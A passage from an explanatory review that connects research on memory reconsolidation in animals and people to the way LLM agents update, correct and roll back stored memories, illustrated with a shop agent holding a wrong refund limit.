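The dispute also affects the latent-cause model, which Monfils co-authored. One of the model's main aims was to explain the effect of the ten-minute gap. In the model, the animal keeps updating its beliefs during the gap. In the numerical example, two further rounds of updating would lower the expected shock from 0.71 to 0.53 and make the old cause more likely each time, so later extinction trials would be more likely to revise the old memory. The explanation is elegant, but the effect may not exist in people, so it can't be used as evidence for the model.

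The firmest finding is therefore that in many species, from crabs and honeybees to rodents, certain treatments weaken a learned response when given soon after recall, but not when given without recall. Surprise matters in many of these experiments, and extinction usually leaves the old memory in place. It is much less certain that the treatments erase memories, or that the effect can be reliably reproduced in people. Most of this research concerns fear and craving, so it offers little direct evidence about false beliefs.

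### How an opened memory can get worse

The clearest evidence on factual memory comes from experiments by Hupbach and colleagues, in which recall made memory less accurate. Participants learned one list of items and later studied another. Some were reminded of the first list just before they studied the second. When these participants later tried to recall the first list, they included many items from the second, but they rarely included items from the first list when recalling the second. Participants who had no reminder mixed up few items between the lists.

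One interpretation is that the reminder made the memory of the first list unstable, which allowed the new items to become part of it. Gershman and colleagues describe a rival explanation that doesn't involve instability. The reminder may have put people back in the mental context of the first list, so that they learned the new items as part of it. Either way, the participants correctly learned a second list and ended up with a worse memory of the first. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich similarly found in 2009 that recalling an event made eyewitnesses more open to misleading suggestions about it.

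Recall can also strengthen a memory that ought to fade. In some animal experiments, a reminder without extinction training afterwards temporarily strengthened a weak fear. In the latent-cause model, this happens because the reminder makes the old cause seem active again, so the animal is readier to act on the memory even though it has learned nothing new. Some drugs given after recall have also strengthened memories. If a memory is false, each recall that strengthens it makes the error harder to correct.

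A treatment can also disrupt the wrong memory. Eisenberg and colleagues trained medaka, a small fish, to fear a signal. A protein-blocking drug given after one reminder reduced the fear. Given after several reminders, the same drug disrupted the new memory that the signal was safe, and the fish were afraid again the next day. Anyone giving such a treatment needs to know which memory is dominant at that moment, but the two cases can look much alike from outside.

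A prediction error also doesn't show whether the memory or the new information is wrong. A witness who correctly remembers a stop sign will be surprised when a lawyer mentions a yield sign, and that surprise could allow the false detail to alter an accurate memory. In the fear experiments, the researchers knew that the signal no longer predicted a shock, so they could count every loss of fear as an improvement. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to check the new information before it replaces the old.

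## Updating an agent's memory at recall

A program can edit any entry in an agent's memory at any time, without the agent recalling it first. Recall is still a practical time to update entries. A shop's owner can't review thousands of them, but the few that the agent has just retrieved are about to affect a decision, and the task may supply evidence about whether they are right. Several research groups have built systems around this idea and borrowed the word "reconsolidation" for them.

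### Three operations with one name

Papers on agents use the word for at least three operations:

- **Changing links:** the entries stay as they are, and the system adjusts how easily one leads to another.
- **Changing content:** the system rewrites an entry, for example from "the refund limit is $500" to "the refund limit is $200".
- **Storing a competing entry:** the old entry stays, and the system adds a new one that contradicts it.

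The false sentence changes only if its content is edited, but a competing entry can still correct the agent's behaviour if retrieval leaves out the old one. *TEPA* (2026) does this by keeping active and revoked entries apart. It counts two entries as conflicting when they share a key, such as "refund limit", but give incompatible values. Hu and colleagues describe a general move in this direction, from replacing old entries outright to softer updates that take time into account. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends the term further to include raising or lowering a whole memory's weight in retrieval without editing it.

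Most memory systems do none of this at recall. A-MEM rewrites the descriptions on old notes and Graphiti marks old facts as no longer valid, but both make these changes in response to a new message, whether or not the agent has ever used the old entry.

### REALM changes the links

*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes REALM, a system that updates its memory after every question. REALM stores people, events, longer episodes and facts as points in a graph. Each link between them has a type (such as causal), a short description and a weight from 0 to 1. To answer a question, the agent finds starting entries, follows promising links from them and keeps at most ten entries. These entries and the links among them form the recalled subgraph.

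After the answer, a language model reviews the subgraph, with the question and answer as feedback. It works out which entries supplied the evidence, which gave useful background and which were misleading. It then proposes changes to the links and gives each change a confidence, c. For a link of weight w, where w_min is the lowest weight allowed, the rule comes to this:

- Add a link: w = 0.8c
- Strengthen a link: w ← w + c(1 − w)
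- Weaken a link: w ← w − c(w − w_min)

Suppose a link of weight 0.5 connects a customer's coat return to the shop's rule on receipts, and the model wants to strengthen it with a confidence of 0.6. The new weight is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A second strengthening at the same confidence would bring it to 0.92, since each one closes 60% of the remaining gap. If the model had chosen to weaken the link instead, and w_min were 0.1, the weight would have fallen to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26. (The 0.1 is for illustration, as Song and colleagues give no value. Their prompt also states the rule for new links differently, with the confidence itself as the weight.)

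A link's weight makes up 40% of the score that determines whether the agent follows it, and the match between the link's description and the question makes up the other 60%. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the score, which is enough to reorder links with similar scores but not enough to make the agent follow an irrelevant one.

REALM did well on two standard tests of memory for long conversations. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

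| Test | Best competing system | REALM without link updates | Full REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 68.80 | 73.96 | 75.97 |
| LongMemEval | 63.80 | 62.98 | 65.11 |

Link updates added about two points on each test. On LoCoMo, most of REALM's lead came from how it builds and searches the graph. On LongMemEval, the updates moved REALM from just behind the best competitor to just ahead of it. That test asks only one question about each history, so there was no earlier recall to learn from, and the researchers had models write one to six practice questions per history using the sessions that contained the answer. Real users won't reliably ask about the right part of an agent's memory just before they need it, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

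None of this is evidence that REALM corrects false memories. The update prompt forbids the model to change the content of any entry, so an entry that was false before recall is still false afterwards. Accuracy on questions about facts that had changed rose from 84.72% to 88.89%, or roughly three more correct answers, most likely because better links helped the agent find or use a newer entry it had already stored. REALM can merge new information into an existing entry or mark the entry as superseded, but it does this when the information arrives, and that step was the same throughout the comparison.

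Link updates could make an error harder to correct. If the agent approves a $450 refund because it recalled "the refund limit is $500", the reviewing model may treat that entry as key evidence and strengthen the links to it. The agent would then retrieve the false limit more easily when handling the next customer's request. This is an inference from the rule, as Song and colleagues didn't test REALM on planted or mistaken memories.

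### ZenBrain's four bands

A system that edits content at recall needs some way to decide when to edit. Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, proposes to base the decision on prediction error. When new information arrives about a recalled memory, the update engine scores the mismatch between them from 0 to 1 and chooses one of four actions:

| Prediction error | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Confirm the memory |
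| 0.1 to just under 0.3 | Edit part of it |
| 0.3 to just under 0.7 | Integrate the new information into it |
| 0.7 or more | Store a new episode |

The bands follow the pattern in the animal research, where a moderate surprise seems to open a memory to change and a large one starts a new memory. Their usefulness depends on how the engine measures surprise, and it does so by counting shared words:

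mismatch = 1 − (words found in both texts) / (words found in either text)

The engine also subtracts 0.1 unless the recall and the update belong to the same session. The design adds 0.2 when the texts contradict each other, but the program never applies that addition. The next table applies the formula to a stored memory that reads "The refund limit is $500", with invented messages that arrive in a later session. It omits an adjustment based on simulated brain chemicals, which would not change any of the outcomes at its baseline settings.

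| New message | Mismatch | After subtracting 0.1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund limit is not $500 | 0.17 | 0.07 | Confirm |
| The refund limit is $200 | 0.33 | 0.23 | Edit |
| Nobody ever approved $500, so follow the manual | 0.82 | 0.72 | New episode |
| Customers can get back up to $500 | 0.91 | 0.81 | New episode |

A message that directly denies the memory counts as confirmation, because it shares every word with the memory except "not". The message that agrees with the memory gets the highest mismatch of the four messages. A language model that compared meanings would do better on these sentences, and the four bands don't require word counting.

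In October 2026, Bering published a corrected version of the paper after an audit. The corrections affect nearly every safeguard in the engine. Stable kinds of memory were supposed to have higher thresholds for change, but the code that performs updates never read those thresholds. The engine was supposed to log each update with a copy of the original, but it tried to write to database columns that did not exist, so it stored no events. The rollback function marked an event but did not restore anything. The engine also did not modify any of the stored facts, which other code wrote.

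The earlier version also reported that the engine chose the right band 95% of the time. For 92% of the test pairs, however, the "right" answer came from the same threshold rule that the test was meant to check. The engine matched the label on three of the eight pairs labelled by hand. ZenBrain's published score on LongMemEval came from a separate scoring program, so it isn't evidence for the bands either. So far there is no good evidence that the four bands work.

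### A mismatch doesn't reveal which side is wrong

Even a perfect measure of contradiction wouldn't show which side is wrong, as in the earlier case of the witness and the yield sign.

A little probability makes this concrete. Let p be the chance that the memory is right and q the chance that the new message is right. Assume that the two are independent and that two wrong values never happen to match. Once they disagree, the chance that the message is the correct one is:

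q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

Suppose an agent remembers $200 from the manual (p = 0.9), and a colleague who isn't sure says $500 (q = 0.6). The colleague is right with probability 0.06/0.46, or about 13%. Now suppose the agent remembers $500 from the colleague (p = 0.6), and a manager says $200 (q = 0.9). The manager is right with probability 0.36/0.46, or about 78%. The agent should keep its memory in the first case and replace it in the second, but a rule based only on the mismatch would treat the two cases the same, because both are disagreements between $200 and $500.

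Many systems avoid the question by favouring the newest information. In *FadeMem* (2026), a newer memory weakens an older one that it contradicts, and the effect grows with the difference in age, up to a limit. A contradicting memory could therefore weaken a refund limit copied from the manual two years ago more than it would weaken a rumour stored last week. AGM, the leading formal theory of how to revise beliefs, makes the same assumption. The criticisms listed in *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) include that AGM always accepts new information and has no way to mark where a belief came from.

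When an agent's stored memories don't determine how to resolve a conflict, it has to look outside its memory or ask someone. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) constructs 541 such conflicts, 227 of which are contradictions between sources.

Changing the thresholds reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. If the system edits readily, a rumour can overwrite a fact, and in a recall-triggered system this can happen whenever the fact is recalled. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) presents a test of whether recall makes a system more likely to accept speculation. If the system is reluctant to edit, it may store a true correction as a separate episode and leave the error active. The word-counting example makes both mistakes with the same settings. It would edit a correct "The refund limit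 is $200" after a colleague wrote "The refund limit is $500", yet it would store "Nobody ever approved $500, so follow the manual" as a new episode.

Making established memories harder to change doesn't solve this, because a false memory can become established too. ZenBrain's design includes a second gate that becomes stricter as a memory's age, number of uses and confidence score increase. By Bering's calculation, from day 239 the gate would block every update to a core fact with at least ten uses and full confidence, however large the mismatch. The gate has blocked nothing in practice, because no code writes the records it needs. If it worked, it could block every correction to a false refund limit that the agent had used weekly for eight months, even if none of those uses had tested the limit.

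### Errors that recall doesn't reach

An update at recall can't fix a memory that the agent never recalls. A support agent with a false refund limit in memory might handle hundreds of requests for $40 or $80 without recalling the limit. The first time it does, for a $450 request, the error could already lose money. REALM reviews its memory after it has answered, which would be too late in this case, because the limit has to be checked before the refund is paid.

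Surprise is also an unreliable trigger here. A customer's request for $450 doesn't contradict a remembered limit of $500, so the prediction error is zero and the agent has no reason to reopen the memory. For memories that authorise something costly, the action itself should trigger the check, even if nothing looks wrong. The owner also needs to search the whole store occasionally for errors nobody has noticed.

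### Why fetching the evidence isn't enough

Once a check has started, the next step is to show the agent the true evidence, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) suggests that this often fails if the agent also sees the false memory. In cases where a stored memory conflicted with factual evidence, an agent using mem0 answered correctly 70.0% of the time when it had retrieved only the evidence, 36.4% when it had retrieved both, and 6.5% when it had retrieved only the memory. These groups contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the drop from 70.0% to 36.4%, but probably not all of it.

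When the researchers followed up with "Are you sure?", the agent's results fell by 22 to 46% on tasks where it should have used a personal memory, and it relied more on misleading or outdated memories. The question prompts the agent to reconsider but adds no new information, and the same memory is still in the context window.

One sensible precaution, which the benchmark didn't test, is to have a first model call read the evidence without the disputed memory and write down the limit. A program or a second call then compares that answer with the memory. Kwon's agents decided correctly when they saw both the evidence and the memory, but they had a staff directory that their instructions described as authoritative.

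### A cautious procedure, applied to the refund limit

The procedure below combines parts from several systems, and no study has tested it as a whole. In the example, the agent's store contains "the refund limit is $500", and a customer asks for a $450 refund.

1. **Recall.** The agent retrieves the $500 entry. Because the entry would authorise a payment, the program holds the payment and loads the entry's provenance.
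2. **Compare.** The program looks for anything else in the store about refund limits, since the customer's request doesn't conflict with the entry. It finds an older entry, taken from the manual, that gives $200.
3. **Fetch the original evidence and an independent source.** The original evidence is the chat transcript, where the colleague wrote "I think the refund limit went up to $500." The independent source is the current manual, which still says $200. A model call that hasn't seen the $500 entry reads both. It reports that the manual gives $200 and that one person believed the limit had changed.
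4. **Propose a change.** The agent drafts a correction to $200 and attaches the two pieces of evidence. The manual might be out of date, so the draft goes to the manager. Until the manager replies, the agent can't use either entry to approve a refund above $200.
5. **Keep the old version.** The program prepares the $200 entry as a replacement and records that it replaces the $500 one. The old text stays in the store, outside ordinary retrieval.
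6. **Commit or revert.** The manager confirms that the limit has always been $200, so the program makes the new entry current and marks the old one "never true". If the manager later finds a memo that did raise the limit, the program can follow the recorded link and restore the $500 entry.

The transcript shows that the entry misreports its source, because the entry omits the colleague's doubt. That alone would justify suspending the entry, but it doesn't establish the true limit, since a hesitant colleague can be right. The agent can get the correct limit from the manual and the manager. If the owner has deleted the transcript, the agent can still correct the number but may never learn how the error arose.

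The same steps should leave a correct memory unchanged. Suppose the memory store contains $200, and the colleague's message giving $500 arrives while the agent is using that entry. The agent finds that the stored figure came from the manual and that the colleague was only guessing. It proposes no edit, records $500 as an unconfirmed alternative and continues to use $200.

The draft in step 4 should change only the number. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that keeps rewriting its entries gradually loses the conditions attached to them, so a procedure that rewrote every recalled memory would do damage even when it found no errors. If the check finds no conflict, the program should leave the text unchanged and log the check. The log should include which source the program consulted, because recalling an entry repeatedly doesn't add evidence for it.

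### What supports the individual steps

Keeping the old version has the strongest experimental support. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built a store that holds one current value for each subject and links it to the value it replaced. In 140 simulated cases, the store learned where an object was and then received a mistaken update. A retraction later said that the update was wrong, without repeating the original location. These are the percentages of cases in which each system recovered the original location, among those where it had accepted the mistaken update:

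| Memory system | Retraction came at once | After 32 unrelated events |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced value kept and linked | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced value deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Original messages, searched when asked | 97.9 | 92.0 |
| Graphiti | 0 | 0 |

Graphiti failed even though it still had the original location in every case, because it had closed the old fact and has no operation to reopen one. (Its figure after 32 events is based on only 16 cases.) Keeping the old text therefore doesn't guarantee recovery. Either the system needs a recorded link and a way to follow it back, or the agent has to reconstruct the history from the original messages, which worked slightly less well as unrelated events accumulated.

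Qin and Lu also tested conflicts that could not be resolved immediately. Two reports gave different locations for an object, with nothing to indicate which was right until a later check. Their store kept both reports, flagged the conflict every time and answered correctly in 97.9% of cases after the check. An agent that searched the original messages detected the conflict almost as often but answered correctly in only 57.1% of cases after the check, and Graphiti did so in 39.3%. This supports keeping the $500 claim as unconfirmed in step 4 instead of making the agent decide immediately which version to accept.

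These tests used short, formulaic sentences, and the retraction or later check was always correct. Qin and Lu leave conflicts between sources of different authority to future work, so their results show how to undo a mistake once somebody has identified it, but don't help an agent find it. Both versions of their own store accepted the mistaken update almost every time because it looked just like a valid one.

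Their store also did worse on natural conversations. When a small model answered questions about changed facts from the store's current values, it got 52.6% right, compared with 69.2% when it searched the original messages. The store missed changes that people mentioned in passing and filed the same fact under several names. Using a larger model to extract the facts raised the score to 61.5%. A shop that used this kind of store should keep the transcripts searchable as well.

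The proposal and commit steps have working precedents, but less evidence supports them. *Memanto* (2026) describes a system that detects contradictions before saving a new entry, then lets the agent replace the old entry, keep it, or store both with a flag for human review. The prototype in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) keeps a history of each field and runs checks before committing a change. Neither system can rank the manual above the colleague unless someone has written that into its rules.

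The procedure requires extra model calls, adds some delay and takes a few minutes of the manager's time, so it suits only the high-stakes entries that also justify fuller records. It can also fail unnoticed if the source used for the check isn't really independent. If a colleague had updated the manual by copying the agent's own answer about the $500 limit, the check in step 3 would show perfect agreement. Even when the procedure works, it corrects only the entry that the agent recalled, so the rule "approve refunds under $500", which is a separate entry, needs its own repair.

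## Repairing conclusions drawn from a wrong memory

Correcting a stored refund limit from $500 to $200 doesn't change the memories derived from the old figure. These might include the rule "approve refunds under $500", a saved reply telling customers they can get up to $500 back, and a policy summary that lists the limit as $500.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm done by conclusions that stay in memory after the wrong fact behind them is corrected. In each of 50 simulations, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts about invented companies, ports and factories, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions by applying a given rule to several facts, and stored each answer as a new memory. Twenty steps after a fact arrived, a program checked it and corrected it if it was wrong.

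The researchers then asked 462 questions that an outdated conclusion could affect. With the source fact corrected but the old conclusion still in memory, accuracy was 0.907. Accuracy rose to 0.996 when they removed the conclusion. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length gave 0.991, so the harm came from the old conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

The loss was larger on questions from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark in which later facts replace earlier ones. These questions need several look-ups in a row, such as finding a product's maker and then the maker's home city. The agent stored the intermediate answer, which a later fact sometimes made wrong. In 38 such cases, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 55.3% correctly with the old answer in memory and 92.1% without it. In 24 cases where the stored answer was still right, keeping it made no difference.

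### Withdraw first, then rebuild

Most memory systems leave these conclusions in place. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, by deleting or correcting a source or changing how a tool works. Afterwards, the agent could still use between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of later actions used outdated information, compared with 100% with no update at all. The 100% figure suggests that the test covered only actions that relied on affected entries, so these results don't show how often an ordinary agent would go wrong.

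The researchers' own system, MemoRepair, works in five steps:

1. **Trace.** A program starts from the changed entry and follows recorded links to everything derived from it, directly or through other entries. It ignores links that only connect similar topics.
2. **Withdraw.** It takes all of these entries out of service before repairing any of them.
3. **Rebuild.** It produces new versions from the corrected fact, evidence that the change didn't affect, and entries it has already rebuilt. It can rerun a calculation or have a model rewrite a summary. If too little evidence remains, it leaves the entry out.
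4. **Validate.** It tests each new version, for example by checking its format and trying it on known tasks.
5. **Republish.** It returns a new version to service only if that version passed and so did every rebuilt entry it relies on.

Withdrawing outdated entries before repairing them protects customers during the repair. Without that step, the repair took about half as long, but every outdated entry stayed available until it finished. The validation step needs more than one kind of test. Checking only the format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only performance on known tasks gave a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks reduced the rate to zero in this experiment, though a new version can pass them all and still be wrong in some future situation.

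Rebuilding costs computing time, so MemoRepair chooses which entries are worth it. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system rebuilds entry i and 0 if it doesn't. The entry has a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and λ sets how heavily costs count. The system maximises:

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

It can't choose an entry that is impossible to rebuild. If entry i needs the new version of entry j, the constraint xᵢ ≤ xⱼ prevents it from choosing i without j.

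Suppose the corrected refund limit affects four entries. The values and costs here are invented, and λ is 0.3, as in the main experiments.

| Entry | Needs first | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for approving refunds | Nothing else | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Saved reply based on the rule | The rule | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Summary of last year's refunds | Nothing else | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |
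| Forecast based on the summary | The summary | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

The rule isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the reply depends on it, and the two together score 0.9. The summary and the forecast together score −0.4, so the best choice is to rebuild the rule and the reply and leave the other two withdrawn. With hundreds of entries, nobody could compare every combination, so Zhao and colleagues convert the choice into a minimum-cut problem, a standard network problem that a computer can solve exactly.

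The answer depends heavily on the values, which someone has to set. A real shop would surely value its refund rule more than this. Chae and colleagues gave every entry equal value when they tried the same selection method in their own simulation, and the method selected all 2,659 candidates for rebuilding, so it saved nothing.

After MemoRepair had run, no affected entries remained in service. This result depends on the complete record the researchers gave the program of what each entry came from, which it used to withdraw every affected entry. Withdrawing those entries without rebuilding any would also have left none in service. When the researchers randomly deleted 1% of the links in the record, 17.7% of affected entries stayed in service, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did.

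A missing link has such a large effect because it can hide every entry beyond it. The figures roughly fit a typical entry that can be reached only through 19 links in a row. Losing 1% of links would then hide the entry about 17% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹), and losing 5% would hide it about 62% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁹). Shorter chains are less fragile. In the supply-chain simulation, repair still reached 85% of the wrong conclusions after the researchers removed 10% of the links.

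MemoRepair also restored only 5.1% to 45.1% of the withdrawn entries it considered repairable, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. The lowest figure came from deletions in one benchmark, where most derived entries needed the deleted source as an input. Attempting every possible repair would have restored 5.5% to 48.8%, so selecting which repairs to attempt lost few entries, and it reduced the resources used for repair by 24 to 43%.

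It isn't clear how much the restored entries helped, because the paper's task score is calculated from which entries the system repaired, not from how well the agent did its work. Leaving entries withdrawn may cause errors. In the supply-chain simulation with GPT-5.6 Luna, errors rose from 0.53 to 0.71 per simulation when every affected conclusion was removed and none were rebuilt, probably because many of those conclusions were right and were needed for later questions.

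MemoRepair can also use unlearning methods when an error has reached the model's weights. In one test, repairing only the weights left outdated information in 83.4% of later actions, because the stored text hadn't changed.

### Which conclusions are now wrong

A stored conclusion can depend on a corrected fact and still be right. In the DeepSeek runs of the supply-chain simulation, there were 2,630 cases in which a stored conclusion depended on a fact the program had just corrected. The conclusion was now wrong in only 682 of them (26%).

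A conclusion can still be true after a memory it was based on turns out to be false. Suppose a shop accepts a return without a receipt if the customer has either a bank statement showing the purchase or a loyalty account that lists it. One customer seems to have both, so the agent stores "this return is allowed". Later, somebody notices that the bank statement was for a different purchase. The return is still allowed, because the loyalty account lists the right one.

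Chae and colleagues call B a certificate, meaning a set of inputs whose values guarantee the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. A alone was also a certificate when the agent stored its conclusion. The program needs to record links from only one of these two certificates.

Suppose the program recorded only the link from B to the conclusion. The correction to A then doesn't prompt the program to recheck the conclusion, which does no harm because the conclusion is still right. If B also turns out to be false, the program follows the recorded link to the conclusion. The agent must then work out the conclusion again from all the current inputs, including A, and gets "not allowed". If the agent looked only at B, it wouldn't know whether the bank statement was still valid.

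Suppose the agent sends a return to the manager if at least two of four warning signs are present. The first three are present, so any two of them form a certificate. The program records links from the first and second.

- If the third sign turns out to be false, the program does nothing. Two signs remain, and the stored conclusion is still right.
- If the first sign turns out to be false, the program follows its link and the agent recalculates. The second and third signs are still enough, so the conclusion stays and those two become its new certificate.
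- If the second sign then turns out to be false too, the new links lead back to the conclusion. Only one sign is left, and the agent changes its answer.

If a program records only the inputs whose removal alone would have changed a conclusion, it can lose track of what the conclusion depended on. Suppose it drew a conclusion from three warning signs, and removing any one of them would not have changed the result. It would then record no links. If two of the signs later turned out to be false, the wrong conclusion would stay in memory and the program would have no way to find it.

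Chae and colleagues prove that certificates are enough under certain conditions. The agent must apply each rule correctly, the links must always include a certificate, and each repair must recalculate the conclusions it reaches from all of their current inputs, in the right order. The rules and the pattern of dependence must also stay fixed. Every stored conclusion will then agree with the facts in memory, whatever order the corrections arrive in, though some of those facts may still be wrong.

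In the experiment, each time the agent stored a conclusion, a language model identified the memories that supported it. In runs with the longest chains, which had five levels of reasoning, these links led to only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but to 95% of the wrong ones with one agent and 100% with the other. The next table averages over all chain lengths, with ranges covering the two agents.

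| Links recorded | Wrong conclusions reached (%) | Recalculations per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100 | 8.2 |
| Inputs chosen by a language model | 98–100 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Only inputs that would change the answer alone | 83–85 | 3.3 |
| Random links, equal in number and accuracy | 66–68 | 6.2–6.3 |

The random links show that it matters which half of the record the program keeps. The model's choices included a certificate for more than 99.8% of the conclusions the agent had worked out correctly. A second model recorded more of the inputs, which led to more recalculations but revealed no more wrong conclusions.

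The links can also help correct the agent's own mistakes. In one case, a project met a rule requiring at least two of four conditions, but the agent wrongly stored "no". The language model linked that answer to two inputs recorded as false, which seemed to support it. When a correction changed one of them to true, the program followed the link and the agent changed its answer to "yes". The right answer was "yes" both before and after the correction, so a program that looked only for answers the correction should change would have missed this error.

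Zhao and colleagues score repairs by counting every affected entry still in service as a leak. By that measure, the language model's choice of links would have leaked 44 to 45% of affected conclusions, although nearly all the leaked conclusions were correct. Counting only wrong conclusions makes more sense for a correction. But the stricter measure suits a customer's request to delete personal data, because an entry can contain private details even if other evidence supports its conclusion.

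The savings depend on conclusions having more evidence than they need. In the MemoryAgentBench questions, each look-up needed the one before it, and 94 to 100% of the affected intermediate answers changed. Repair using the model's links was about as accurate as repair using the full record, but it saved little work. The refund rule, "Approve refunds under $500", resembles these chains. It rests on a single fact, so the program can't leave out its one link.

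Recording certificates can also use more tokens than it saves. One language model used about 102,000 tokens per simulation to choose the links, while the shorter repairs saved only 2,100 to 2,500. A cheaper model used 12,500. A program that already knows the rule can record the links in under two milliseconds, for example by linking a conclusion to whichever warning signs are present. Linking to the signs present doesn't work for every rule, though. It reached only 41 to 42% of the wrong conclusions on a set of rules that included "exactly two of four", where an extra sign can reverse the answer.

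Most agent memories have no explicit rule. Chae and colleagues leave free-form summaries to future work, but they point out that each claim in a summary would need its own certificate. If the summary is stored as one entry, the agent has to rewrite all of it whenever the evidence for any claim changes. Small, separate entries should therefore be easier to repair than a long profile.

### Repairing what the agent did

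By the time the shop corrects its refund limit, the agent may have used the wrong limit in plans, answers and payments. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that repairs those plans, answers and payments as well as the memory store. The method starts after a task has gone wrong and somebody has identified the false memory.

A repair program can trace the effects of a false memory only if the agent's software has already logged each memory it read and each claim, plan, tool call, result, answer and change to memory, along with what each one was based on. The program follows these recorded dependencies forward from the false memory, ignoring later steps that don't depend on it and keeping any affected step that also has independent support. It then deletes the false memory and reruns the unsupported steps that the final answer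 needs, including tool calls.

In one test case, a false memory gave a store's price for a product as $88.67, so the shopping agent recommended another store at $66.95. The first store actually charged $63.99. Deleting the false price wasn't enough, because the agent also needed the correct one. The new method found it by rerunning the price comparison, while all of the other methods failed this case.

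Using GPT-4o, the method gave a correct final answer in 85.3% of 150 invented shopping, travel and customer-support cases. The best alternative, having a language model plan the repair, succeeded in 77.3% and took an average of 9.8 model calls, compared with 5.7 for the method.

The repairs were less durable, however. The researchers loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. Of the cases that had succeeded before, 26.6% now failed, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Most of the failures involved outdated facts, where the failure rate was 78.1%. The test also counts a missing answer as a failure, so some of these agents may have lost the old fact without gaining the new one. Rerunning about three quarters of the original steps, instead of about an eighth, reduced the overall failure rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case.

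GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this weakness may not apply to newer models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, 9.1% of the new method's successful repairs later failed, compared with 10.8% of the alternative's. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. The new method's initial success rate was lower with both models, at 73.3% with Gemini and 66.0% with Qwen.

The method's test for independent support is its weakest part. A step passes if even one of its sources is unaffected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a travel plan with a destination and a budget would pass if an unaffected source supported only the destination. Across the 150 cases, the program checked 143 derived memories, passed 141 and set none aside. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about repairing derived memories. Its results come mainly from deleting the false memory and rerunning the steps that produced or used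 it.

Chae and colleagues show how a wrong entry can be kept because one of its sources is intact. Suppose exactly two of the four warning signs were present, and one turns out to be false. The stored decision to involve the manager is now wrong, but the other sign is still valid, so the test keeps the decision. When they applied this test in the supply-chain simulation, it kept every conclusion and left as many errors as making no repair.

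However, they had adapted the test and left out the step that reruns the final answer. Their rules also combine several inputs, whereas one intact source can be enough when two sources independently confirm the same fact. The result counts against using the test for rules that combine inputs, but it doesn't show that the whole method fails. A better test would check whether the remaining evidence still proves the conclusion, which is what a certificate establishes.

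Changing the agent's records can't bring back money it has paid out. If the agent refunded $450, somebody can find the payment in the log but must still decide whether to ask for the money back. Rerunning a payment is also risky because the shop could pay the same refund twice. Ding and colleagues describe research in which agents restored to an earlier state write slightly different requests, which outside software treats as new. To prevent a second payment, the program has to keep a record of completed payments and give the restored agent that record instead of sending the request again.

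### What each repair needs on record

A June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback. That count combines restoring a stored fact, undoing part of a multi-step task and reversing an effect in the outside world. The last is the hardest and is rarer still, so the count probably makes it look more common than it is. The survey isn't a census, but many of its searches were for rollback and related topics, so the low count is unlikely to be the result of poorly targeted searches.

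They also found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what it cost. That seems slightly overstated, since MemoRepair, which they discuss, reports repair costs. The August rollback study has since measured both success and cost.

Rollback may be rare partly because a developer can't add it after something has gone wrong. The agent needs to have kept the right records from the start, and deletion, correction and rollback each require different records.

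| Operation | What it must do | What must already be on record |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove a source and whatever still contains it | Every copy and derived entry, including summaries, search indexes and saved prompts |
| Correction | Replace a fact and fix the conclusions it made wrong | Links that include a certificate for each conclusion, all of its other inputs, and the way the agent reached it |
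| Rollback | Find and undo the effects of a false memory, including actions | The entries behind each action, the earlier state, completed outside effects, and a way to compensate for those that can't be reversed |

Deletion requires the most complete list of derived entries, but not the evidence to rebuild them. A correction can work with fewer links, but it fails if the other inputs are missing. In the supply-chain simulation with GPT-5.6 Luna, hiding a quarter of the needed inputs from the agent raised errors after repair from 0.04 to 1.76 per run, even though the program had a complete record of the links.

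Correction and rollback depend on old evidence, which the shop may have to destroy if a customer asks it to delete their data. Ding and colleagues note that a log nobody can alter is good for tracing errors, but data can't be deleted from it on request. After a deletion, the shop may have to withdraw some conclusions permanently because it no longer has the evidence to rebuild them.

The refund limit is an easier case, since the evidence is a colleague's message and a manual. With complete records, the program could withdraw the $500 rule, the saved reply and the summary, rebuild them with the $200 limit, and give the manager a list of every payment that relied on the rule. If the agent didn't record which memories it used for each payment, the shop could still search its payment system for refunds above $200 made after the colleague's message. The results would include refunds the manager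 had approved individually, so somebody would have to check each one.

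## Testing whether an error has become lasting

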